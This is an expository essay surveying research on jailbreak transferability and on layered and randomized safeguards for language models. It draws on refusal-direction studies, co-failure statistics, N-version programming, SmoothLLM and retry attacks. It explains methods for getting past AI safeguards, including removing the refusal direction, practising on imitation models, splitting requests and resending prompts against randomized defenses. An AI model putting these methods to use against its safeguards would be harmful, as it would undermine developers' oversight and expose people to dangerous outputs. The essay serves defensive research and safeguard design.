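Removing this direction from a model's activations made the model answer harmful requests it had previously refused, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and that harmful prompts averaged (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0), so only the first number matters for refusal. A harmful prompt at (4, 3) is close to the harmful average on that number, and the model refuses. If an attacker adds a suffix that moves the prompt to (1.5, 4), its first number is close to the harmless average, and the model may answer. The suffix has moved the prompt 2.5 units away from refusal and 1 unit sideways.

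Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, measured these quantities to find out why some suffixes transfer. For each of four small open models, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions and tried every suffix on the 99 other questions, for 990,000 combinations per model. The suffixes that transferred were mainly those that pushed activations strongly away from refusal. Sideways movement mattered less, and how much it mattered depended on the model. Questions whose activations lay less along the refusal direction before a suffix was added were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between the original question and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation. Some suffixes failed on the question they were made for but worked on others.

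Suffixes also transferred between models. Those made for Llama 3.2, the harder of the two models to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than suffixes made for Qwen did on Llama. A likely explanation is that a suffix strong enough to jailbreak a resistant model is more than strong enough for a weaker one. If so, even gibberish suffixes partly exploit something models have in common, since any model trained to refuse must separate the requests it refuses from those it answers.

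A single direction later turned out to be too simple an account of refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimization to search for directions that cause refusal when added and prevent it when removed, while leaving answers to harmless prompts nearly unchanged. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of such directions, in which any positive combination of a few basic directions also controls refusal. They also found directions that work independently, so interfering with one leaves the others unchanged.

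A developer who wants to vary refusal between deployments, as LLM salting does, has more to vary when there are several independent directions. But changing only one of them leaves the others in place, and an attack that works through the others may still transfer.

### Why jailbreaks transfer

Whether an attack transfers between two networks can depend on where it enters. For example, network A stores the number it receives and then outputs it, while network B stores the negative of the number and then outputs the negative of what it stored. Both always output the number they received, so no user can tell them apart. Adding 1 to the input raises both outputs by 1, so that attack transfers perfectly. But if the input is 5 and an attacker can add 1 to the stored number, A's output rises to 6 and B's falls to 4, so that attack does not transfer.

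*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves the same point mathematically for a simple setting and reports experiments on real models. Attacks on a language model's internal representations jailbroke the model they were built for but failed to transfer to others. Attacks through the ordinary input transferred between models that handle both images and text. Attacks on the internals of those models could also transfer if their internal representations were similar enough. Customers of a hosted model can only use the ordinary input, so merely rearranging the internals, as a compiler shuffles code, does not protect against their attacks.

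Real models don't all give the same outputs, so transfer between them is a matter of degree. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied 20 open models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten answers from each model to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts. Pucella and Schneider's definitions require checking whether two outputs match, but models word their answers differently each time, so the researchers had another model score each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. The jailbreak's strength is the average of the ten scores, and its success is the highest. A prompt that gets nine refusals and one complete answer has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1.

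They then measured how similarly two models represent harmless prompts. Suppose the prompts closest to a bread recipe request are about cake, pasta and ovens in model A, and about cake, pasta and wheat prices in model B. The two lists share two of four distinct prompts, so the similarity is 0.5. Angell and colleagues did this with the 100 nearest neighbors of each of 10,000 prompts. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also showed good transfer, but no highly similar pair showed poor transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

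To test whether similarity between models causes jailbreaks to transfer, researchers took three pairs of models and trained one model in each pair to imitate the other's answers to about 52,000 harmless instructions. In the pair with the largest gain, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator became more effective on the original, even though the imitator had never seen the original answer a harmful request. Imitation probably changes a model in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't isolate similarity as the cause. The result is still a problem for developers who rely on monitoring accounts, because an attacker could practise on an imitation where the developer can't see.

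In the later conference version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), Angell, Brinkmann and He report that persona jailbreaks transfer far more often than those that hide the request in a cipher. They suggest that natural-language attacks use what models have in common, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models. Xu and colleagues likewise class cipher attacks among those that exploit model-dependent weaknesses. Cipher jailbreaks may therefore be a better target for diversification than gibberish suffixes, although the two studies used different models and measures of transfer.

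The cheapest way to produce many variants of a model is to fine-tune one pretrained model (train it a little further) in many slightly different ways. Such variants are likely to share weaknesses. In *One Leak Away* (2025), a predictor that used only the shared pretrained model's internal representations identified which jailbreaks would transfer to a fine-tuned version it had not encountered. Its accuracy was around 75% or higher for models derived from Llama 2, though the share of jailbreaks that transfer may be quite different from this figure. The result implies that an attacker who has the pretrained model can work out a good deal about a variant without querying it.

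Different jailbreaks may also work in similar ways inside one model. *jailbreak steering generalization*, an early account of the research in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026), describes extracting the typical change in activations that each type of jailbreak causes, then reversing it to steer a model back toward refusing. Steering against one type also helped to prevent others, which suggests a common mechanism. A developer can use this to make one repair cover several attacks, but an attacker can expect the same mechanism in other variants.

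These experiments mostly concern refusals trained into open models. Leading hosted models also have guard models around them, and developers might set these up quite differently from one another or from one product to the next.

### Where safeguards can draw the line

The four-step argument requires variants to behave alike only for legitimate users, so they can still respond differently to an attacker. Two models may both be able to write a thriller about a poisoner while their safeguards allow different amounts of chemistry in it. One guard model may check only the finished answer, and another the whole conversation. A jailbreak that gets past the first may fail against the second, even though the models they protect both have every ability the attacker uses. This is the strongest reply to the claim that diversification can't stop jailbreaks written in ordinary language, and it makes the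 difference between the two kinds of flaw a matter of degree.

Each safeguard can be treated as the set of requests it lets through. Every useful safeguard must let through legitimate requests, and the argument guarantees transfer only for harmful requests that look exactly like legitimate ones. Any other request can be allowed or blocked with little inconvenience to honest users, and safeguards may differ in which of these they allow.

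Suppose that 30 of 100 jailbreak prompts look exactly like legitimate requests, so every safeguard lets them through, and that each safeguard blocks a random half of the other 70. The first safeguard lets through 30 + 35 = 65 prompts. Of those 65, a second, independent safeguard lets through the same 30 and, on average, half of the other 35, or 47.5 in total, so about 73% of the prompts that work on the first transfer to the second. With ten independent safeguards, almost no prompts besides those 30 work on all of them. If the safeguards all block the same half, which could happen if developers train them on the same examples, all 65 prompts transfer however many safeguards there are.

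Role-play and splitting a request both use shared abilities, but role-play can be easier to block. A story can change how a request reads, but if the answer contains working instructions for a weapon, a guard model that examines answers can block it regardless of the story. Splitting can keep such instructions out of any single answer. Each question may be one that a student would ask, so a safeguard that judged questions separately would have to turn away students to stop the attacker. A safeguard that considers the whole conversation, or several of a user's conversations together, has more evidence to use.

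Angell and colleagues also recommend safeguards outside the model, in the form of separate classifiers that a developer can test and replace without retraining the model. They argue that strengthening refusal training isn't enough to make it safe, because attackers can imitate the model. They didn't include such classifiers in their experiments, so the experiments don't show whether jailbreaks transfer less between them.

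Pucella and Schneider's remark about specifications also applies here. The shop could fix its form by requiring positive quantities. Nobody has such a simple rule for harmful chemistry questions, since the same question can come from a student or a poisoner. Two safeguards may therefore give different results because one is wrong, or because the request is a hard case on which sensible people would also disagree. In a hard case, varying the safeguard means that some honest users get an answer and others don't.

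## Stacking safeguards that fail on different inputs

A developer can stack several safeguards around the same model instead of varying one. Xu and colleagues distinguish five points at which a defense can act, from the model's training to the finished answer, and a stack can have a layer at each. People who recommend stacking usually expect such different layers to fail on different inputs.

How much stacking two safeguards helps depends on co-failure, which is when both let the same input through. In the earlier example, each safeguard let through 65 of 100 jailbreak prompts. If their failures had been independent, about 42 prompts would have got past any two safeguards (0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42). The average for a pair was 47.5, because 30 prompts got past every safeguard.

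### The co-failure formula

Let p₁ be the share of attack prompts that get past one safeguard and p₂ the share that get past another. The share that get past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two safeguards' failures. It is 0 if a prompt that beats one safeguard is no more likely than any other prompt to beat the second, positive if it is more likely to, and negative if it is less likely to.

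Suppose each of two safeguards lets through 20% of attack prompts, so p₁ = p₂ = 0.2. The share of prompts that gets past both is 0.2 × 0.2 + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If the safeguards fail independently (ρ = 0), 4% of prompts get past both. If ρ = 0.6, 13.6% do, more than three times as many. An attacker who tries prompts at random from this pool needs 5 attempts on average to get past one safeguard, about 7 to get past the correlated pair, and 25 to get past the independent pair.

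Even in the correlated pair, the second safeguard blocks 6.4 of the 20 prompts in every 100 that the first lets through. A third may add almost nothing, though. For example, a correlation of 0.6 can arise if 13% of prompts beat every safeguard and each safeguard independently lets through 8% of the rest. Each safeguard alone then lets through about 20% of prompts, and two together let through 13.6%. A third lowers the figure to just over 13%, and adding more can't bring it below 13%.

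Stacked safeguards can also block more prompts than they would if their failures were independent. If ρ were −0.25 in this example, every prompt that beat one safeguard would fail against the other.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers encountered co-failure long before anyone stacked safeguards on language models. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs every version and takes a majority vote. Its cost mostly limited it to safety-critical work. According to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with multiple versions again now that language models write programs cheaply.

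If two versions of a program each fail on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, both will fail on only one input in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified missile-defense system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, using a specification that an earlier experiment had helped to clear of ambiguities, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

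Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. In two tests, eight programs failed together. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them, so a system that needed only one of the two to be right would have gained nothing by adding the Californian program.

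Roughly half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Four students compared angles by comparing their cosines, which works in mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others had to check whether three points lay on a straight line and forgot one of the two angles at which this happens. Neither mistake came from the specification. The students had not copied from one another, but they gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. The student who had done the most professional work of this kind still wrote a program with several of the common faults.

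Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend beyond the one problem they had set, and that N-version programming might still work, only less well than independence would predict. Its advocates criticized the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in which they accused some of them of misdescribing the work. Later opinion is mostly close to Knight and Leveson's. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's 2001 review, *Modeling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that diverse versions are more reliable than a single one, but no agreement on how much more. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot confirm independence in systems that hardly ever fail. Safeguards on language models fail often enough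 that researchers can at least measure how much their failures overlap.

### Hard inputs and complementary weaknesses

Separately written programs fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied this idea to intrusion detectors, which watch a network for signs of attack. Let θ_A(x) be the chance that detector A misses a particular attack x, and let Q_A be the average of that chance over all attacks. Then, for two detectors that fail independently on any given attack,

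P(both miss) = Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance term is positive when A and B tend to miss the same attacks. If the same process produced both detectors, θ_A and θ_B are the same function, and the covariance is positive unless every attack is equally hard to detect.

Suppose that half of all attacks are worms and half are attempts to guess passwords. Detector A misses 5% of the worms and 35% of the password attacks, or 20% on average, and detector B has the same rates. If their misses are independent within each attack type, together they miss (0.05² + 0.35²)/2 = 6.25% of attacks, compared with 4% if their misses were independent overall. Detector C misses 55% of the worms and 5% of the password attacks, or 30% on average. But under the same assumption, A and C together miss only (0.05 × 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.05)/2 = 2.25%, so the two detectors with the lowest average miss rates form the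 weaker pair.

An attacker who knows these rates won't divide their efforts evenly. Against A and B, they would only guess passwords, and 12.25% of their attacks would go unnoticed. Against A and C, they would do best using worms, and 2.75% would go unnoticed. Combining safeguards with complementary weaknesses still helps when the attacker chooses the method, provided the defender has considered the available methods.

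Littlewood and Strigini call this tailored diversity, where the designer makes each layer strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others. Separation, which only keeps the development teams apart, can at best approach independence. Forced diversity, which makes the teams use different methods, could in theory do better than independence, but the designer doesn't know in advance which failures the methods will share. Nearly all the proposals they reviewed for diversity in computer security relied on separation or forced diversity. They also complained that published tests of detectors usually gave only an average score, although choosing a pair requires the results for each type of attack.

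### Variants that run side by side

When a compiler generates the variants, the defender controls how they differ, and a monitor can raise an alarm when they behave differently. This is multi-variant execution, the side-by-side arrangement that Pucella and Schneider analyzed. Galois, a software research company, developed a version for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Galois' *Protecting Applications with Automated Software Diversity* describes the aim as creating variants that behave alike on harmless input and differently on malicious input. The attacker can't send a different input to each variant, so a single input has to work on all of them at once.

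Galois' *Automated Software Diversity* gives examples in which an additional protection weakens a set of variants. An attack that succeeds against one variant with probability P therefore does not always succeed against N of them with probability Pᴺ.

In one example, an attacker overflows a buffer to replace a return address. The function they want to reach is at a different address in each of two variants. Both variants receive the same input, so they get the same return address, which can be right for only one of them. The other crashes or behaves differently, and the monitor comparing them raises an alarm. Now suppose the developer also shuffles the variables stored near the buffer, which by itself makes some overflows harder to aim. The return address is now at a different distance from the buffer in each variant, so a long enough input can place the correct address for each variant where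 that variant will read it. Both variants then jump to the function the attacker chose, and the monitor detects no difference.

*Composition Challenges for Automated Software Diversity* (Davis, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) gives several combinations of safeguards that are vulnerable together, though none is vulnerable alone. In another of Galois's examples, a variable records whether the user is an administrator. Each variant scrambles its data with a different key, so an attacker who overwrites the variable gets unpredictable values. But the program treats any nonzero value as "yes", and a random value is almost never zero, so every variant grants access and their behavior matches. The developers fixed this by having the monitor compare the exact values, which differ.

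They advise choosing the differences between variants deliberately. Two of the variants should have the same data layout but different code positions and scrambling keys, so that an overflow reaches the same variable in both with a value that can work in only one. A third should store its data in the opposite order, so that the data after the buffer in the other two comes before it in the third. *Composite Software Diversification* describes a strategy for selecting transformations that together perform better than any one of them alone.

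A language-model developer can't copy this arrangement directly, because two models will word the same harmless answer differently, so a difference in their outputs doesn't indicate an attack. Stacked safeguards usually follow a simpler rule and block a request if any layer flags it.

### Seven safeguards against two attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured whether safeguards on language models fail on different inputs, which they say nobody had done for any pair. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 with weak refusal training, and later repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily. They chose a weak model for the main experiment because measuring how failures overlap requires enough failures to compare.

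Two adaptive, automated attacks searched for prompts that would get a harmful answer to each of 100 harmful requests. One, a genetic search, recombined fluent sentences and kept the combinations that worked best. The other used a second language model, which read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran everything three times, so each percentage below is out of 300 attempts.

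| Safeguard | What it does | Success of genetic search | Success of rewriting attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | Classifies the prompt and the answer | 3% | 19% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Answers four slightly garbled copies of the prompt and goes with the majority | 65% | 19% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | Looks for signs of harm in the model's activations | 73% | 21% |
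| Token-anomaly statistic | Flags odd-looking text without using a model | 74% | 24% |
| Early-layer probe | Looks for the same signs in an earlier layer | 75% | 21% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds standing instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 7% |

Against the genetic search, the guard model cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. The perturbation aggregator reduced it slightly, and the other five safeguards made no measurable difference. Some of those five had worked very well against simpler attacks. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt that ended in a gibberish suffix but none of the fluent prompts. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 undisguised harmful requests but none of the 300 that the genetic search had optimized.

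The rewriting attack was much weaker overall, partly because it tried about 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with about 720 for the genetic search. Yet it got past the guard model 19% of the time, more than six times as often as the genetic search. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the guard detects the genetic search's recombined sentences as a jailbreak attempt, while the rewriting model makes the request itself read as harmless.

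They note in the guard's defense that about 81% of the rewriting attempts failed, but 78% failed with no safeguard. The guard may have done almost nothing against this attacker, since the margin of error around the 19% success rate with the guard, from 15% to 24%, includes the 22% success rate without it.

The refusal-priming prompt showed the opposite pattern. It was useless against the genetic search but cut the rewriting attack's success rate from 22% to 7%. The guard model and the priming prompt have complementary weaknesses, like detectors A and C, and a developer who tested only against the genetic search would have discarded the priming prompt. Stacking both would provide a strong layer against each attack, although a third kind of attack might beat both.

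### Three measures of overlap

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three easily confused quantities. Two safeguards have a shared vulnerability if an attacker can get the same harmful requests past each one separately and have them answered, using a new prompt for each safeguard. Co-failure occurs when one prompt gets past both, as in the formula above. The success rate against the assembled stack is how often an attacker succeeds when working on all the layers together. For example, suppose a fluent prompt gets past a gibberish filter, a gibberish prompt gets past a guard model, and both ask for the same dangerous recipe. The safeguards share a vulnerability to that request, but neither prompt would get past both.

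Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment gives no evidence that any two safeguards share a weakness beyond some requests being easier to attack with. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, attack success across requests correlated at 0.488 to 0.646. But repeated runs of the same genetic search against the model with no safeguards correlated with each other at an average of 0.620. Only five of the 15 pairs exceeded this baseline, the largest by 0.026, and the margin of error on a pair's correlation was typically about 0.34 wide.

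Most of the agreement comes from some requests being easier than others. After Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how readily the undefended model answered each request, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. Knight and Leveson's students produced the same effect with their geometry. The drop doesn't mean that the safeguards are independent. The 0.620 also shouldn't be used in the co-failure formula to estimate how often one prompt beats two safeguards, because it compares requests and the prompts were different each time.

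To measure co-failure, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts from all the searches and tried each one on every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts and both passed on the model's own answers, so the correlation is not evidence of a shared blind spot.

A low correlation can mislead just as badly by suggesting that failures are nearly independent. The guard model blocked 786 of the 800 prompts, and its failures had a correlation of only 0.071 with those of the undefended model, even though every prompt that got past the guard also worked on the undefended model. The correlation was low because attacks succeeded on about 1.4% of the prompts with the guard and 73.5% without it, and 0.071 is the highest value the formula allows for those two rates. A developer comparing safeguards therefore needs p₁, p₂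 and a test with no safeguard, as well as ρ.

The genetic search succeeded in 7 of 300 attempts against the full seven-layer stack, which includes the guard model, and in 9 against the guard alone, a difference too small to be meaningful. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also tested the other six layers without the guard. Multiplying the six layers' attack success rates, which assumes they fail independently, predicts success on about 14% of requests. Counting the requests on which every layer failed when tested alone gives a more realistic prediction of 47%. The actual rate was 57%, compared with 65% for the best single layer, and the margins of error for these two rates overlap.

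None of the four pairs of safeguards tested did better under attack than its stronger member alone. On Llama-2, the six-layer stack let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with the 1.3% predicted from its layers' separate results. The refusal-priming prompt alone let through 5.3%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions, because some layers change the prompt or instructions that later layers see. Chance in the attack may account for much of it. If two separate runs against the undefended model each succeed on 74% of requests, with the baseline correlation of 0.62, the formula predicts that both will succeed on only about 67%, even though there is no defense. Counting only the requests on which separate searches all succeeded therefore makes any stack look stronger than it is. The likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic, which hardly interfere with anything, show a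 gap of about this size, with 65% predicted and 72% actual. Under either explanation, a developer has to attack the whole stack to find out how strong it is.

### How much a correlated layer is worth

These were small, old models, and the safeguards came from published research rather than production systems. Each attack was a single prompt rather than a conversation, and each attacker used only one strategy. Alotaibi and Ahmed say their results may not carry over to leading models. Their method also fails when safeguards are strong. On Llama-2, where the undefended attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests, the baseline correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.50 between pairs of runs, which is too unstable to use for comparison.

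A second safeguard still helps whenever it blocks anything that the first lets through, even if their failures are not independent. It lowers the success rate by p₁ × (1 − c), where c is the share of the first safeguard's misses that the second also misses. In the example with two safeguards at 20% and ρ = 0.6, c is 0.68, so the second safeguard lowers the success rate by 6.4 percentage points.

The value of those points depends on the attacker. Suppose an attacker needs 20 harmful answers and, as before, runs a one-in-1,000 risk of exclusion with each attempt. Against one safeguard, they need about 100 attempts and have a 90% chance of avoiding exclusion for that long. Against the correlated pair, they need about 147 attempts and have an 86% chance. An independent pair would require 500 attempts and cut the chance to 61%. The correlated second layer mostly delays this attacker, while an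 independent one is a serious obstacle. Neither pair helps against someone who has a universal jailbreak that works on both layers.

Any layer can also block harmless requests, and the full seven-layer stack on Vicuna refused 83% of harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones. A developer can justify such refusals only if the layer stops attacks the others miss, so this evidence supports testing each candidate against several kinds of attack and keeping those with different weak points.

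Even a well-chosen stack is a fixed target for attackers, and Alotaibi and Ahmed note that researchers have already beaten layered pipelines by breaking their stages one after another.

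## Fresh randomness on every query

Attackers could break layered safeguards stage by stage partly because the stages stayed the same between attempts. Per-query randomization makes a new random choice for each request. For example, a safeguard might alter a few random letters of the prompt before it reaches the model, or pick one of several guard models at random to check it. ASLR, by contrast, keeps one layout until the program stops, and a compiled variant or a salted language model keeps its secret even longer. These systems normally apply the same protection to a repeated input, whereas a per-query safeguard may block an input once and let it through the next time.

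Fresh randomness on every query prevents an attacker from fitting an exploit exactly to the protection, which will have changed by the time the exploit arrives. The drawback is that an attacker who fails can send the same exploit again.

### The retry result

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this drawback the "nag factor", after research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. Suppose a randomized safeguard stops a certain input with probability p, and each draw is independent of the last. The chance that it stops the input N times in a row is p × p × … × p, or pᴺ, so the input gets through at least once with probability

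1 − pᴺ.

If a defense blocks an input with probability 0.95, independently on each query, an attacker who submits it 50 times gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

The defender could instead make the random draw once and reuse it for every query. If each input has a 5% chance of getting past a random draw, this fixed version will admit about 5% of inputs and block the rest however often the attacker resends them. A version that redraws on every query also admits about 5% of inputs on the first try, but it will have admitted about 40% at least once after ten tries and 92% after 50.

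Averaged over all possible draws, a fixed safeguard stops an input with probability p, even if the attacker submits it N times. A safeguard that draws fresh randomness on every query stops all N attempts with probability pᴺ, which is never larger than p and is strictly smaller when 0 < p < 1 and N > 1. This comparison holds on average but can fail for a particular input, because an unlucky fixed draw may admit something that fresh draws would nearly always stop.

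How much retrying helps an attacker depends on how a safeguard's failures are spread across prompts. Suppose two safeguards each stop 95 of 100 harmful prompts on the first try. One has an independent 5% chance of missing any prompt on each try, and the other always misses the same five. After fifty tries per prompt, the attack success rate is 92% against the first safeguard and still 5% against the second. A tester who sends each prompt only once can't tell them apart.

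Language models behave a little like randomized safeguards even when nobody intends it, because they normally choose their words partly at random. A model may refuse a prompt and then answer it on the next try. Xu and colleagues measured a related kind of variation by having each of 13 attack methods write ten prompts for each of 12 harmful questions. One method, which uses a language model to rewrite the request, had mixed results on all 12 questions, while the most consistent method had mixed results on only one. The ten prompts for each question were different, so some of the variation came from the attacks rather than the models.

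An attacker facing a fixed safeguard can reword the input instead of resending it. If rewording takes no effort and each new wording has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 50 wordings will get through with the same 92% probability. The retry result therefore matters most when resending is much easier than rewording, as it is for someone who has copied a jailbreak from a forum and doesn't know why it works. It doesn't apply to guessing a memory layout, where the attacker already changes the input with every guess.

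### What the randomness was contributing

Lucas and colleagues also removed the randomness from three published defenses for image classifiers to see what would be lost. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The attacks changed a photograph too little to alter what a person would see in it, but enough to make the classifier put it in the wrong category.

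One of the defenses, randomized smoothing, classifies many copies of a picture, each with random noise added, and picks the most common answer. The researchers made a fixed version that used the same noise patterns for every picture. To simulate repeated attempts on the random version, they classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture and divided the results into groups, counting each group as one attempt. Against an attacker who kept trying, the random version was weaker than the fixed one at every group size they tested, including the 100 copies used in the published design.

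They then attacked both versions with a search that uses the classifier's internals to find damaging changes. With at least five noisy copies in the vote, the two versions resisted the search equally well. The researchers concluded that the protection came from voting over many slightly different copies, and that drawing new noise each time added nothing.

Fixing the noise, however, loses randomized smoothing's mathematical certificate, a guarantee that changes below a certain size won't alter the answer, because the proof depends on the noise being fresh. An attacker who knows the fixed noise could in principle design a change to suit it, but in the experiment, attackers who knew the noise did no better than those who didn't.

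The other two defenses use purification, which adds noise to a picture and then cleans it with a generative model in the hope of removing the attacker's change along with the noise. In one of them, the generative model scores how closely a picture resembles its training data, and the cleaning raises that score. Holding the noise fixed made almost no difference to this defense.

DiffPure, which cleans pictures with a diffusion model, classified 88% of the pictures correctly under attack when it used fresh noise. Accuracy was 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% with two alternating patterns. Three patterns in rotation did as well as fresh noise.

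Lucas and colleagues emphasize that the fixed version kept 76% of the original's robustness (67% against 88%), so most of the protection came from the cleaning. But the share of pictures it got wrong rose from 12% to 33%, which is a large loss for a defender. Since a secret with only three possible values is easy to guess, the alternating patterns seem to have helped more by disrupting the attack's search than by being secret. The search improves a picture in small steps, and the noise would have changed from one step to the next. A search that allowed for all three patterns at once might have done better.

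### Averaging over the draws

Attackers have had a general method for such searches since 2018, when Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner argued that many defenses of image classifiers gave a false sense of security. Attacks at the time calculated how each small change to a picture would affect the classifier's answer. Some defenses made that calculation unreliable, so the attacks failed, but a better search could still find the damaging changes.

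Randomness makes the calculation unreliable because each result reflects a single draw. Suppose a change lowers the classifier's confidence in the right answer by one point on average, while the random draw typically moves it ten points up or down. The attacker can learn almost nothing from one measurement about whether the change helps. Averaging M measurements shrinks the noise to 10/√M points. With 100 measurements the noise is one point, about as large as the effect, and with 400 it is half a point, so the attacker can usually tell whether the change helps.

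The attacker therefore looks for an input x that does well on average over the random draws r:

choose x to maximize (1/M) × [S(x, r₁) + S(x, r₂) + … + S(x, r_M)],

where S(x, r) measures how close the attack comes to succeeding on draw r. This is known as expectation over transformation. One defense that fell to the idea applied random transformations to each picture. Its designers had written in 2018 that randomization made networks "much more robust to adversarial images", but later attackers built the same transformations into their search and overcame it.

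Averaging lets an attacker get past the randomness by using more computing time. In the example, each step takes 400 times as much work, but the attacker has to find the input only once. Because the finished input works on most draws, it also works for most people who copy it. The attacker must be able to make similar random draws on their own computers, which is normally possible if the defense's design is public, as Kerckhoffs's principle assumes. Without a copy of the protected model or a close imitation, the attacker has to take the measurements by sending queries that the developer can see.

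### Scrambled copies and a vote

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applies randomized smoothing to language models. It relies on gibberish suffixes being fragile. For some kinds of change, altering a tenth of a suffix's characters cut its success rate below 1%. The defense makes several copies of the user's prompt and randomly alters some characters in each, by inserting new ones, replacing scattered ones or overwriting a continuous stretch. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides which answers are harmful. If more than half are harmful, the user receives one of the harmful answers. Otherwise, the user receives one of the others.

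Against gibberish suffixes, using two copies with a tenth of the characters replaced cut the attack success rate from 98% to 14% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3% on Llama 2. With more than six copies, the rate fell below 1% on both. The defense did less against PAIR, a rewriting attack like the one Alotaibi and Ahmed used. It halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate 29-fold on GPT-3.5.

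Robey and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker. The usual suffix search can't work directly on SmoothLLM, so they ran it on an imitation of the defense that allowed the necessary calculations, then tried the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM itself. These did no better than suffixes made for an undefended model. But the test adapted the attack that SmoothLLM handles best, and a more dangerous adaptive attacker would abandon gibberish suffixes.

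Suppose the safeguard takes a vote over ten scrambled copies, and let α be the chance that any one copy produces a harmless answer. If α = 0.7, at least five copies will produce harmless answers about 95% of the time, so the vote is considerably safer than a single copy. If α = 0.2, at least five will do so only about 3% of the time. The vote then makes things worse for the defender, because an attack that survives scrambling in 80% of copies gets past the vote in about 97% of attempts.

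Even at α = 0.7, the safeguard is vulnerable to retries because it blocks 95% of attempts, the case worked out above. An attacker who resends the prompt 50 times succeeds with probability 91%. Using 20 copies lowers this to 58%, and using 50 copies lowers it to about 5%. More copies make the vote come out the same way nearly every time, so the safeguard resists retries better as it becomes less random.

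However, the copies require much more computation, and Xu and colleagues class SmoothLLM among the defenses that run the model several times for each prompt. Robey and colleagues reply that finding one suffix takes about 256,000 queries, while SmoothLLM seldom needs more than 20 to defeat it. This comparison is too favorable to the defense, because an attacker can reuse a suffix that works, while the developer must run the extra copies on every request, including those from honest users.

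Scrambling also makes ordinary prompts harder to read. On a test of physical common sense, with 20 copies and 5% of the characters altered in each, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Robey and colleagues found that a variant which answers the unscrambled prompt after a stricter vote did as well as the undefended model on a test of following instructions.

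### Later tests of SmoothLLM

Later work has evaluated SmoothLLM less favorably. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) concludes that character scrambling gives only moderate protection against attacks like PAIR and reduces ordinary performance too much. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) tested all three kinds of scrambling against PAIR, AutoDAN (a genetic search for jailbreak prompts), and a new attack that depends less on particular words.

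| Protection | PAIR | AutoDAN | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 90% | 92% |
| SmoothLLM, replacing characters | 48% | 56% | 100% |
| SmoothLLM, inserting characters | 62% | 78% | 96% |
| SmoothLLM, overwriting a stretch | 52% | 74% | 100% |

SmoothLLM weakened the two older attacks, though both still succeeded about half the time or more. The new attack succeeded slightly more often with SmoothLLM than without it. In *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026), another attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct also rose, from 86% to 95%, when SmoothLLM was added. SmoothLLM made little difference on the other models tested.

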